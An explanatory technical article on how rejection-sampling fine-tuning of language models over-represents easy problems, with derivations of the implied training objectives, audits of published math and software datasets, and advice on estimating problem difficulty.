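# Easy-problem bias in rejection-sampling fine-tuning and how to correct it

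## How the filter-and-fine-tune loop comes to favour easy problems

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, or rejection tuning for short, trains a language model on answers that a language model wrote. A developer takes a collection of problems with known solutions, has a model attempt each one several times, discards the attempts that fail an automatic check, and trains a model on the rest. The method is most common in mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check a result and worked solutions written by people are expensive.

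Models get easy problems right more often than hard ones, so easy problems supply most of the answers that pass the check, and some hard problems supply none. As an unintended result, the training set has a larger share of easy problems than the collection the developer started with.

### The loop, step by step

1. The developer assembles problems whose correct result is on record. For a mathematics problem that is usually a number, and for a programming problem a suite of tests.
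2. A model writes several answers to each problem. Each answer contains some reasoning and a final result. The sampling is partly random, so the answers differ. One sampled answer, before any check, is a *draw*.
3. A *verifier*, usually a short program, compares the final result with the reference or runs the tests, and accepts or rejects the draw.
4. The accepted draws, or *kept answers*, go into a training set next to their problems. The developer then runs ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's parameters so that each kept answer becomes more probable given its problem.
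5. The newly trained model goes back to step 2. One pass through sampling, filtering and training is a *round*.

Most verifiers check only the final result, so an answer with faulty reasoning can pass by luck (a *false positive*).

The loop took its present shape between 2022 and 2023. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) had a model write one answer to each problem and, where it failed, try again with the correct result as a hint. *STaR* then retrained the original model on the answers that reached the right result, and repeated this until performance levelled off. The name "rejection sampling fine-tuning" comes from *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023). That paper ran one round on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with 100 sampled answers per problem, and raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter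 LLaMA from 35.9% to 41.7%. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) used several rounds on harder problems, in a method it named ReST-EM. It sampled 32 answers per problem on the competition mathematics set MATH and 64 on introductory programming problems from the APPS set.

Later systems still use the loop, often as one stage among several. *AdaSTaR* (Koh, Oh and colleagues, 2025) cites the reasoning models Kimi k1.5 and DeepSeek-R1, whose developers both included such a stage. The answers can also come from a different model than the one being trained. For *OffSeeker* (2026), a recipe for training a web-research agent, the developers sampled from proprietary models, checked the results for tool errors, format, correctness and overall quality, and trained their own model on the 33,000 records that passed. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues,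 2025) found that a version that trains only on accepted answers performed competitively with GRPO and PPO, two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms. Because the method is still used and still competitive, the skew in its training data remains a problem.

### Pass rate, coverage and pass@k

The *pass rate* of a problem is the probability $p$ that the verifier accepts one draw for it. It depends on the problem, the model and the sampling settings. A stronger model has a higher pass rate on most problems, and the same model's pass rate may change with temperature (the setting that controls how random the sampling is). Developers can't observe $p$ directly, but they can estimate it from samples. If the verifier accepts two of eight draws, a rough estimate of $p$ is 0.25.

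*Coverage* is the share of problems with at least one kept answer. *Pass@k* is the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ draws. For a single problem with pass rate $p$, all $k$ draws fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^k$. If the developer draws $k$ times for every problem and keeps everything the verifier accepts, coverage equals the model's observed pass@k on the training problems.

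Pass@k can be much higher than the average pass rate, because a problem with a low pass rate still yields a correct answer eventually. In *DART-Math*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sampled from DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, on a subset of the MATH test problems. With more than 100 samples per problem, the model solved 90% of the problems at least once.

### Where the skew comes from

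Most builders of such datasets use *equal sampling*, which draws the same number of answers for every problem and keeps every accepted one. Tong and colleagues identify this rule as the main cause of the bias. With $k$ draws, a problem with pass rate $p$ contributes $kp$ answers on average, and it is left out of the training set with probability $(1-p)^k$.

In an example set of 300 problems, 100 have a pass rate of 0.9, 100 have a pass rate of 0.3 and 100 have a pass rate of 0.01, and the model generates eight answers to each problem.

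| Pass rate of the 100 problems | Expected kept answers, k = 8 | Share of the training set | Problems expected to vanish, k = 8 | Problems expected to vanish, k = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 720 | 74% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 240 | 25% | 6 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 8 | 0.8% | 92 | 45 |

Hard problems were a third of the collection but make up less than 1% of the training set. About 92 of them have no kept answers, and the remaining eight or so mostly have one each, while a typical easy problem has seven.

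Drawing more samples fixes only part of this. Going from eight draws to 80 multiplies every count in the second column by ten, so the ratio of easy to hard answers is still 90 to one, at 7,200 to 80. That ratio depends only on the two groups' pass rates, not on $k$. More draws do reduce the number of problems left without a correct answer, from 92 to 45 at 80 draws and to practically zero at 800. A developer with a large sampling budget can therefore cover every problem under equal sampling and still have a dataset that consists almost entirely of easy and middling problems.

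A mean pass rate doesn't show how much pass rates vary between problems. The mean for the 300 problems is about 0.40. If every problem had that pass rate, eight draws per problem would produce at least one correct answer for more than 98% of them. With the actual spread, they do so for about 67%. Yuan and colleagues report that the 7-billion-parameter model produced an average of 53.3 correct answers per question from 100 draws. That average is consistent with every question being of middling difficulty, or with half being trivial and the other half nearly out of reach.

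Researchers noticed this bias early. Singh and colleagues wrote that using all accepted answers would leave them with many more solutions for the easier problems, so they kept at most ten per problem. Such a cap reduces the surplus on easy problems but adds no answers for hard ones. In their comparison with human-written answers, only about 5,000 of the 7,500 MATH training problems had any correct generated solution. Yuan and colleagues kept one answer for each distinct sequence of equations, which cut the average number of correct answers per question from 53.3 to 5.25. This deduplication probably acts as an unintended cap on easy problems, since problems with many accepted answers have the most duplicates, but averages per question can't confirm it. Tong and colleagues found a severe skew in published datasets without such measures, and Koh and colleagues found that the imbalance persists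 over later rounds of training.

### What the skew does to the training objective

A lopsided dataset may be harmless, or even what a developer should want. One way to find out is to identify which quantity the training increases, and we can do this exactly for the first training step.

Write $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to problem $x$. The pass rate $p_\theta(x)$ is the sum of these probabilities over all the answers that the verifier would accept. Supervised training on a kept answer moves the parameters along the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, the direction that makes the answer more probable. Let $r$ be 1 for an accepted draw and 0 for a rejected one. If the model trains on its own draws, then on average

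$$\text{equal sampling:}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_{y\ \text{accepted}}\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}=\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(x)$$

$$\text{equal kept answers:}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big|\,y\ \text{accepted}\big]=\frac{1}{p_\theta(x)}\,\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(x)=\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)$$

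If a developer samples equally often for each problem and keeps every answer that passes, the fine-tuning step follows the gradient of the *average pass rate*. If the developer instead keeps sampling until every problem has the same number of accepted answers, each accepted answer $y$ to problem $x$ appears with probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/p_\theta(x)$, where $p_\theta(x)$ is the pass rate. Dividing by the pass rate changes the objective to the *average logarithm of the pass rate*, which weights each problem's gradient by $1/p_\theta(x)$ relative to the first objective.

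In 2022, Zelikman and colleagues described their method as an approximation to a policy gradient (the gradient of expected reward), in which filtering out an answer is equivalent to giving it a reward of zero. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) showed that several popular algorithms maximise different monotone rescalings of the pass rate. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, maximises the pass rate itself. Sampling until each question has $B$ correct answers maximises exactly the logarithm of the pass rate, for any $B$.

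Raising one problem's pass rate from 0.01 to 0.02 increases the average pass rate as much as raising another's from 0.90 to 0.91. Under the logarithm, the first improvement counts about 63 times as much as the second, because it doubles the chance of success. In the 300-problem example, the weights $1/p$ are 1.1 for an easy problem, 3.3 for a middling one and 100 for a hard one.

The logarithm also has a direct link to pass@k. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *RL2ML* (2026) both build on the expansion

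$$\nabla_\theta\log p=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{k}\,\nabla_\theta\,\text{pass@}k .$$

The average pass rate is only the first term, since a problem's pass@1 is its pass rate. The later terms reward a higher chance of at least one success in two, three or more draws. For an easy problem they add almost nothing, because the model nearly always succeeds within two or three draws. For a problem with a pass rate of 0.01, they make up nearly all of the gradient.

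The number of kept answers is a poor guide to how strongly the first step affects each group. Suppose, as a toy case, that the model has one separate parameter $z$ per problem, with $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The gradient of the pass rate is $p(1-p)$, which gives 0.09 for an easy problem, 0.21 for a middling one and about 0.01 for a hard one. Easy problems hold 74% of the kept answers in the example but receive only 29% of the total gradient, because training a model on nearly everything it already writes for a problem changes it very little. Middling problems receive 68% and hard ones 3%. If every problem has the same number of kept answers, the gradient is $1-p$, and the shares become 6% for easy problems, 39% for middling ones and 55% for hard ones.

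These percentages are only illustrative, because a real model shares its parameters among all problems, but older results show a hint of the same pattern. Singh and colleagues sorted MATH problems by the base model's success rate and found the largest gains between 25% and 75%, with smaller gains above and below. That range is roughly where $p(1-p)$ peaks. It isn't a clean test, since they capped the answers per problem and ran more than one round.

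### Is the logarithm the better target?

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer the logarithm of the pass rate. With a single problem, maximizing any increasing function of the pass rate is the same task. With many problems and a sufficiently flexible model, every such function has the same optimum, at which the model solves all of them. They compare the choice to the one between two standard loss functions for classification, where the better one depends on the task. They also object to calling the logarithm a maximum-likelihood objective, which is one that makes the observed data as probable as possible. They argue that the name fits naturally only when a question has a single correct answer.

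*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* takes the opposite view. It treats the written reasoning as a hidden intermediate step and only the final result as the output. On this view, a mathematics problem has one correct output, however many routes lead to it, and the log pass rate is the log-likelihood of the reference answer, which is what a classifier maximises in ordinary supervised learning. This seems a fair reply for problems with one reference answer, but it is less natural for a task with many acceptable outputs that differ in substance.

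A shared optimum also matters little in practice, because developers train for a limited number of steps and stop well before the model solves every problem. The weights therefore determine which problems it learns in that time. This effect has to be measured by experiment, since Davis and Recht say that the choice of weights may affect the course of optimisation but that its effect on a mixed set of questions is hard to guess.

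The 2026 experiments favour the log objective, at least in reinforcement learning. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* describes a method, MaxRL, that approximates this objective by dividing each problem's gradient by its number of successes instead of its number of draws. In one experiment, a small model learned to navigate a million mazes. RLOO, a standard method that targets the average pass rate, did worse with 128 draws per maze than MaxRL did with four. In another, a 360-million-parameter model trained for up to 50 passes over GSM8K. RLOO peaked after about ten passes, and its pass@k fell far below its starting level. MaxRL was slower at first but overtook RLOO at around 30 passes, and its pass@k stayed above the starting level for much of the run.

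The tests on larger models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, mainly compared MaxRL with GRPO. MaxRL had the better pass@k in seven of eight settings and matched or beat GRPO's pass@1. But GRPO already favours hard problems, since its weight grows roughly as $1/\sqrt{p}$ for small $p$. The tests therefore compare a strong tilt towards hard problems with a mild one, and don't measure the gap between the two objectives derived above.

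It is uncertain how much of this carries over to filtered fine-tuning. MaxRL takes fresh draws from the current model at each step, and its practical version also lowers the probability of rejected draws. A stored dataset of kept answers contains neither fresh draws nor rejected ones.

### Where the derivation stops holding

The two lines above assume that the answers come from the current version of the model being trained. Many pipelines break this assumption from the start because another model, the source, writes the answers. The pass rate in $kp$ is then the source's, and the skew favours problems that the source solves most often. The learner may be unable to solve a problem that the source solves nine times in ten, and equal sampling will supply plenty of answers for it. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) states formally that training on a fixed source's accepted answers minimises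 the cross-entropy to that source's filtered distribution. The learner therefore imitates the source's successful answers, which needn't follow the gradient of the learner's own pass rate. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) shows how large the distortion can be for fixed demonstrations. Rewriting the supervised gradient as a policy gradient introduces a factor of one over the learner's own probability for the answer, so an answer that the learner would almost never write gets a very large weight.

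The second break comes with the second step. Once the parameters have moved, the kept answers are draws from an older model. Zelikman and colleagues listed the many steps they took on one batch among their approximations, and in ReST-EM the separation is deliberate: a fixed model from the previous round does the sampling, which makes the method cheaper to run on large models. What survives is a bound. For any positive number $u$, $u\ge 1+\log u$. Applying this to the ratio of new to old probabilities gives

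$$p_\theta(x)\;\ge\;p_{\text{old}}(x)+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\!\left[r\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

Making the kept answers more probable raises the right-hand side, and so raises a lower bound on the pass rate. Qin and Springenberg (2025) use this bound to connect supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*. The bound equals the true pass rate only at the starting point. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) notes, in describing their work, that the bound becomes looser as the model moves away from the one that produced the data. After many steps, raising the bound further may not raise the pass rate.

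The stored dataset's fixed selection of hard problems matters more for the easy-problem bias than the loose bound does. Equal sampling follows the average pass rate only on average over repeated sampling. In the example, eight draws leave about 92 hard problems without a correct answer, and the remaining eight or so carry the weight of the whole group. Reinforcement learning with fresh draws evens this out over time, because each visit to the problems can yield correct answers to different ones. With a stored dataset, ten passes train on the same eight or so hard problems, and the other 92 stay absent until the developer samples again.

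### Too few answers, and no answer

Equal sampling therefore causes two faults. Some hard problems have too few kept answers to have much influence on training compared with easy ones, and others have none. The two faults need different remedies, and a remedy for one can easily be mistaken for a remedy for both.

A developer can treat the shortage without drawing anything new, by giving each problem in the dataset the same total weight however many answers it has. A lone answer to a hard problem then counts as much as seven answers to an easy one. The exact effect is known for a model in its first step on its own draws. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* gives the weight of a problem, relative to the average-pass-rate objective, as

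$$w(p)=\frac{1-(1-p)^k}{p}.$$

With $k=8$, the weight is 1.1 for the easy problems, 3.1 for the middling ones and 7.7 for the hard ones. The first two are close to the $1/p$ of the log objective. The third is far below its $1/p$ of 100 because the weight never exceeds $k$. *ANCORA* (2026) separates the two parts of the formula. Dividing by the number of successes supplies the $1/p$, and the numerator is the probability of getting at least one success. For the hard problems that probability is under 8%, so reweighting restores under 8% of the emphasis they would get from the log objective.

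Giving one answer more weight also helps less than training on several different answers. Yuan and colleagues found that training on all the accepted answers from 100 draws, including duplicates, worked about as well as training on the much smaller set of distinct ones. They concluded that the number of distinct solutions matters more than the raw count. Counting one solution eight times does not show the model a second way to solve the problem, and if that solution is a false positive, the push towards faulty reasoning is eight times as large.

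Reweighting cannot help a problem with no kept answers, so the developer has to obtain one. Sampling further from the same model takes an average of $1/p$ draws per kept answer, where $p$ is the pass rate. That is about 100 draws at a pass rate of 0.01 and just over one at 0.9. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) makes the same point about very difficult problems, where the model puts most of its probability on wrong reasoning and samples are rarely accepted.

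When all eight samples for a problem fail, the developer can't tell how rare correct answers are. Eight failures in a row happen 92% of the time at a pass rate of 0.01 and 66% at 0.05. They happen every time if the reference answer is wrong or the problem is beyond the model. More draws will eventually produce a passing answer at either of those pass rates, but they won't fix a wrong reference answer or make an impossible problem solvable, so the loop can't make progress on such problems by itself. Zelikman and colleagues found that their loop eventually stopped solving new problems because failed problems contributed no training signal, so they added hints. More generally, Davis and Recht point out that if neither the model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer, no algorithm can make progress by fine-tuning on correct answers.

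## Measuring the skew in a dataset

Before choosing a remedy, a developer has to find out how many hard problems have too few kept answers and how many have none. This requires the original problems, the kept answers and some measure of difficulty.

1. Sort the original problems into difficulty levels, including those with no kept answers.
2. For each level, compute the coverage and the mean number of kept answers per problem. Compute the mean twice, once over all problems and once over only those with at least one kept answer.
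3. Divide each level's share of the kept answers by its share of the original problems. A ratio of 1 at every level means no skew.
4. Read a sample of the problems that dropped out, along with their rejected draws.

The two means in step 2 distinguish the two faults. A level that averages two answers per problem may have two for every problem, or four for half the problems and none for the rest. In the 300-problem example with eight draws each, the hard group averages 0.08 answers per problem but about one per covered problem. Its ratio from step 3 is about 0.02.

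### The audit of MetaMathQA

Tong and colleagues did such an audit in 2024. They focused on the part of MetaMathQA, a popular synthetic mathematics dataset, in which GPT-3.5 had written new answers to the 7,500 MATH training problems. MATH suits an audit because human annotators rated the difficulty of its problems from 1 (easiest) to 5.

For comparison, DART-Math builds an equal-sampling dataset of about 590,000 answers with DeepSeekMath-7B-RL. It also examines two earlier recipes, ToRA and MARIO, which sample more answers for problems that the first attempts fail to solve.

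| MATH level | Coverage, MetaMathQA | Coverage, equal sampling | Coverage, ToRA corpus | Answers per problem, ToRA rebuilt | Answers per problem, MARIO rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.1% | 99.6% | 97.7% | 5.01 | 2.01 |
| 2 | 93.6% | 98.2% | 91.6% | 4.99 | 1.98 |
| 3 | 86.7% | 95.2% | 86.5% | 4.95 | 1.94 |
| 4 | 76.6% | 89.8% | 81.3% | 4.77 | 1.89 |
| 5 | 48.9% | 62.9% | 68.0% | 3.84 | 1.57 |
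| All | 82.8% | 84.9% | 83.1% | | |

More than half of the Level 5 problems have no answer in MetaMathQA. Level 5 is the largest of the five levels in the original set, so it must hold at least a fifth of the problems, yet it supplies only 10.5% of the kept answers. The ratio from step 3 is therefore at most about 0.5.

The total coverage reported for MetaMathQA is inconsistent with its coverage at the individual levels. MetaMathQA is between 1.5 and 14 points below the equal-sampling figure at each level, but only 2.1 points below it overall. The overall gap must be a weighted average of the gaps at each level, and Tong and colleagues note in their slides that Levels 4 and 5 contain more than half of the problems. The overall gap should therefore be at least seven points, so at least one of the published figures must be wrong. The Level 5 figure agrees with the main text of the paper, which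 gives 51.1% as the share of Level 5 problems without an answer.

The ToRA corpus has the best Level 5 coverage of the three, but its coverage is lower than equal sampling's at every other level. Its developers had GPT-4 attempt each problem once, then ten more times if it failed, and kept up to four of the correct answers. The extra attempts probably helped at Level 5, but the comparison can't isolate their effect because ToRA also used a different model and let it run code.

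The last two columns describe reconstructions because neither project had released its dataset. Tong and colleagues rebuilt both recipes for plain-language answers, using GPT-4o mini and DeepSeekMath-7B-RL in place of the original models. Under either recipe, a Level 5 problem has about 77% as many answers as a Level 1 problem, which they count as a remaining bias towards easy problems. This bias is much milder than MetaMathQA's, probably because both recipes keep only a few answers per problem. Overall coverage is 93.4% for ToRA and 91.3% for MARIO, so problems with no answers could account for much of the Level 5 shortfall. The published averages don't separate this effect from having fewer answers for the problems that are covered.

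### Why a total can look healthy

Under equal sampling, 37% of the Level 5 problems are missing even though overall coverage is 84.9%, because coverage of the easy levels is close to 100% and raises the average. A problem with one kept answer also counts the same toward coverage as a problem with forty. If a developer added one answer for each missing hard problem in the 300-problem example, total coverage would rise from 67% to 98%, but the hard third would still account for only 9% of the answers.

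The skew nearly disappears on GSM8K. The rebuilt ToRA recipe yields 5.03 answers per GSM8K problem and the MARIO recipe 2.02, each about the same as that recipe yields for Level 1 of MATH. Tong and colleagues explain that most GSM8K problems are easy enough for a model to solve within a few draws. When nearly all pass rates are high, drawing the same number of answers for each problem leaves nearly the same number of kept answers for each.

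The skew depends on the source model as well as on the problems. The older model that Yuan and colleagues sampled failed on nearly half of its GSM8K attempts, so its pass rates could differ widely between problems. Finding little skew on GSM8K with a strong model is therefore weak evidence that a weaker model, or harder problems, would also produce little. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) reports that on DeepMath, a harder collection, the specialised 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct solved about 40% of the problems on almost every attempt and about 18% on almost none.

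### Audits of software tasks

Software tasks rarely come with difficulty levels, so published audits are less complete. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) introduced 2,438 tasks in which an agent has to fix a reported bug in a real code repository and pass its tests. In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model made about 30 attempts at each task in a simpler subset of 230. The paper reports a bias towards easy tasks. Keeping at most one successful answer per task leaves 36 answers, keeping at most two leaves 62, and keeping at most three leaves 82, compared with 172 when there is no cap.

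These counts are enough for a partial audit. Only 36 tasks had any success, which is a coverage of 16% if the counts refer to the whole subset. Twenty tasks had three or more successes and supplied 150 of the 172 answers, so 9% of the tasks account for 87% of the training data.

The same paper's main training set has 491 successful attempts, sampled from stronger proprietary models, on 294 tasks. The paper breaks these successes down by repository. The data-analysis library pandas accounts for nearly a third of all tasks but only 14% of the successes, while another library, moto, accounts for 32% of the successes. Part of this may be because the developers ran many of the attempts only on the simpler subset. Still, a dataset can lose a subject area as well as a difficulty level, and repeating the audit by topic or source takes little work.

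The rejection-sampling baseline in *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) made four passes over the software tasks and kept the shortest success for each. Like any cap on examples per task, this adds no examples for tasks that the source model fails in all four passes.

### Choosing a measure of difficulty

Human difficulty levels are available before any sampling and don't depend on the model. They seem to work well on average, since coverage in the MetaMathQA audit falls at every step from Level 1 to Level 5 in all three datasets. They are much less reliable for a single problem. *RIDE* (2025) compared human ratings of DeepMath problems with the results of 35 models on 2,000 of them and found a rank correlation of only 0.34, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

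Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found a similar mismatch with far more models. They took the results of thousands of models on six benchmarks and applied item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together. In the version they used, model $j$ solves problem $i$ with probability

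$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j-\beta_i)}},$$

where $\theta_j$ is the model's ability and $\beta_i$ the problem's difficulty. Most human measures, such as school grade, had little or no correlation with $\beta_i$. Human levels are therefore adequate for a table with hundreds of problems in each row, but too coarse for deciding how many answers a particular problem should get.

Solution length is an inconsistent measure of difficulty, although it is easy to measure and harder problems should take more steps. Kordi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.56 between answer length and model difficulty on MATH, but −0.28 on MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject knowledge test. The number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty at 0.49 on GSM8K and −0.08 on MATH. The length of model-written answers is also inconsistent. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025), average length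 mostly rose and then fell as questions became easier, and answers to questions the model never solved varied widely in length.

Length is also a poor measure for an audit because a problem with no kept answers has no kept length. *SWE-Master* (2026), which collects attempts at software tasks, reports that most solved samples took between 20 and 60 turns and concludes that most of the tasks were relatively simple. That conclusion requires a comparison with failed attempts. In the *SWE-Gym* data, the median successful attempt had 33 messages and the median failed attempt had 29. Failed attempts varied more in length, and a quarter had nine messages or fewer while a tenth had 100 or more. A developer who wants to use length should measure the reference solutions, which exist for dropped problems too.

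Another option is to ask a language model to rate each problem's difficulty. According to *Reasoning Steps as Curriculum* (2025), such ratings vary with the wording of the prompt, drift when the grader model changes, reflect the grader's stylistic preferences and are fairly expensive to produce. However a developer obtains the ratings, it is better to report the number of problems at each difficulty level than an average. For example, *SWE-smith* (2025) scores easy, medium and hard software tasks as 1, 5 and 9 and averages the scores, so an average of 5 could mean that all the tasks are medium or that half are easy and half are hard.

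For problems without a reference answer, *QueST* (2025) measures how much a model's sampled solutions agree and treats low agreement as high difficulty. This fails when a model makes the same mistake every time, because the high agreement would label the problem easy. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* found such problems in its DeepMath sample, with a high error rate but nearly identical wrong answers.

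The fail rate is the most direct measure of difficulty, because differences in pass rate cause the skew under equal sampling. But the audit is circular if a developer sorts problems by their fail rate in the same draws that filled the dataset. A problem with $k$ draws and fail rate $f$ has exactly $k(1-f)$ accepted answers, so the level where every draw failed has zero coverage by definition, and every other level has 100%. The results show how many problems are in each level, but not which problems are hard and which failed by chance. Difficulty levels assigned by humans, or fail rates from separate draws, avoid this circularity.

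### A pass rate belongs to one model and one setting

*A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao et al., 2026) calls difficulty an "item–model–sampling relation". It recommends reporting the base model, sampling procedure, temperature, number of draws, verifier and date alongside any published pass rate. The term "medium difficulty" has no fixed meaning without these details.

A problem's difficulty depends on the model attempting it. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) sampled 100 solutions to each problem in the MATH test set from each of five Qwen2.5 models and counted the problems each model never solved. The 1.5-billion-parameter model never solved 493, the 7-billion one 185 and the 32-billion one 178. A difficulty table from one model can therefore be badly wrong for another, or for the same model after a round of training.

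Sampling settings can matter as much. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) took 32,737 problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct had solved at most once in four draws and tested two sampling methods on the same model, with eight new draws per problem for each. Ordinary sampling covered 23.75% of the problems, while sampling with randomly injected embeddings (the vectors that represent text inside the model) covered 49.68%.

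A length limit can lower a pass rate by cutting off answers before they reach a result, although the effect is sometimes small. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) raised the limit for a small model from 1,024 to 5,120 tokens (word fragments). The share of truncated answers fell from 9.6% to 3.2%, but the set of problems labelled hard changed no more than when they sampled again at the old limit. Models that write much longer solutions may well be more sensitive to the limit. The share of truncated answers is easy to log, and a high share at the hard levels is a good reason to raise the limit and estimate again.

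### How far off an estimate can be

If all $K$ draws fail, the pass rate may still be well above zero. *REIN* (2026) gives the standard upper bound. Setting the probability of $K$ failures, $(1-p)^K$, equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the highest pass rate that is still compatible with the failures at 95% confidence:

$$p\le 1-0.05^{1/K}.$$

| Draws without a success | Upper bound on the pass rate |
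|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 64 | 4.6% |
| 128 | 2.3% |

For all but the smallest $K$, the bound is close to $3/K$. A similar bound applies when every draw succeeds, so eight successes in eight draws are compatible with a pass rate as low as 69%. *Rethinking the Sampling Criteria in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives an example of two problems that both had a perfect pass rate at the last step of training, but had pass rates of 0.69 and 1.0 over 32 draws. Results in between are no more precise. Two successes in eight draws give an estimated pass rate of 25%, with an exact 95% interval from about 3% to 65%.

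These errors have little effect on the average pass rate for a level, which has a standard error below one percentage point with 500 problems and eight draws each. However, they greatly affect labels on individual problems. Chakma and colleagues labelled a problem hard if its estimated pass rate was at most 0.1, then measured how well the resulting sets reproduced by dividing the number of problems in both sets by the number in either. With 8 to 16 draws per problem, this overlap was 0.63 to 0.73, and they project that reaching 0.90 would take 242 draws. Most of the disagreement was over problems near the threshold.

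When one model's draws come in several batches, pooling them all into a single estimate is better than labelling each problem in each batch and combining the yes-or-no labels. If the labels are combined, the definition of the set depends on the combination rule. With five training runs and the same 292 candidate problems, one rule selected 74 problems and another selected 228.

The evidence conflicts on when a developer can safely call a problem unsolved. *Nice Fold or Hero Call* (2026) found that 19.31% of problems with no success in eight draws gained one by the sixteenth, but only 0.43% gained one in the next eight and none in the eight after that. It therefore settles on 16 draws. Labiad and colleagues resampled problems that had no success in 100 draws, and the new draws solved 11% to 18% of them at pass@50, depending on the model. In another collection, a further 128 draws solved 19%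 of the problems on which the first 128 had all failed.

The two results are compatible if the problem sets differ. If new successes stopped abruptly after 16 draws, that implies almost no problem had a pass rate of a few per cent, since such problems would have kept producing occasional successes. Harder collections evidently contain many problems with pass rates that low. A stopping point from one collection shouldn't be used on another without a test. A developer can test it by making many more draws on a random sample of the apparently unsolved problems.

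### When the same draws grade the problems and fill the dataset

Using each draw both to estimate difficulty and as a possible training answer saves computation, and Tong and colleagues list this reuse as an advantage of the fail rate. But some problems then enter the dataset because of lucky draws, so their estimated pass rates are too high.

In the 300-problem example, roughly eight hard problems have a correct answer, and each has an estimated pass rate of at least one in eight, or 12.5%, although the true rate is 1%. About 27 of the 300 problems have exactly one success. Roughly 20 of these are middling problems, with a true pass rate of 30%, that got fewer correct answers than expected, and seven are hard problems that got more. Estimating difficulty from the same draws that selected the problems gives all 27 the same value.

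*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyses the same error in a different setting, where a developer uses noisy tests to choose among proposed changes to a system. Suppose a change does harm of size $e$, the measurement noise has a standard deviation of $e$, and the developer accepts the change only if it measures as an improvement. The measured effect of an accepted change is then about $1.53e$ too high on average, so a harmful change appears to help by about $0.5e$.

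Thresholds based on a small number of draws have this problem. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) sorts problems by eight draws from the base model, counting six or more successes as easy, two to five as medium and fewer as hard. It uses the same draws to select a training subset of problems with one to seven successes. As the paper points out, this keeps difficulty and selection on the same scale, but a problem with a true pass rate of 0.7 has only a 55% chance of being classed as easy.

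The error can also make a remedy look better than it is. Some problems that failed in one batch will succeed in the next with no change in method, as 11% to 18% did in the repeat test by Labiad and colleagues. Any new method for hard problems therefore needs to be compared with a baseline that uses fresh draws on the same problems. *From Noise to Diversity* includes such a baseline. *FastMCTS* (2025), a tree-search method for generating answers, sorts problems by how often rejection sampling solves them and then compares the two methods at each level. Tree search produces the more balanced dataset. If the same draws were used to set the levels and to compare the methods, the hardest level would include problems on which rejection sampling was just unlucky, and some of tree search's advantage there would be spurious.

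Stopping after a set number of successes adds a smaller bias. Tong and colleagues sampled until they had 192 correct answers per problem, where possible, and calculated fail rates from all the draws. When sampling stops at the $r$-th success after $n$ draws, $r/n$ overestimates the pass rate on average, and $(r-1)/(n-1)$ is the unbiased estimate. With 192 successes the difference is negligible. If sampling stopped at the first success, $r/n$ would average 4.7% for a problem with a true pass rate of 1%.

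The clean solution is to estimate each problem's solve rate from one batch of attempts and fill the dataset from another. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) uses a version of this in a study of partial solutions. It picked 148 ambiguous cases from four attempts at each, made four more attempts, and checked its conclusion on the second four alone. In those, 58% of the cases still had mixed results, so most of the ambiguity was real. If setting aside a batch would take too much compute, a developer can keep every correct answer and make new attempts only at problems whose estimated solve rate is zero or close to a threshold.

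### Reading what dropped out

Reading the rejected draws often shows why a problem has no kept answer, which the counts alone can't show. If most of the draws stop before reaching a result, the length limit is the likely cause. If they reach the right result in an unexpected form, the verifier is rejecting correct answers. Labiad and colleagues used a language model as the judge in training because matching by fixed rules can reject equivalent answers.

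Many different wrong answers suggest a problem that is hard for the model. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* attributes one wrong answer repeated across most draws to a systematic misunderstanding or a strong bias in the model, but an incorrect reference answer would produce the same pattern. Someone has to solve the problem independently to tell which explanation is right. Problems that a much larger model also fails are good candidates for this check. In the counts from Labiad and colleagues, going from 7 to 32 billion parameters reduced the 185 unsolved problems by a net of only seven, and the rest may include faulty problems as well as difficult ones.

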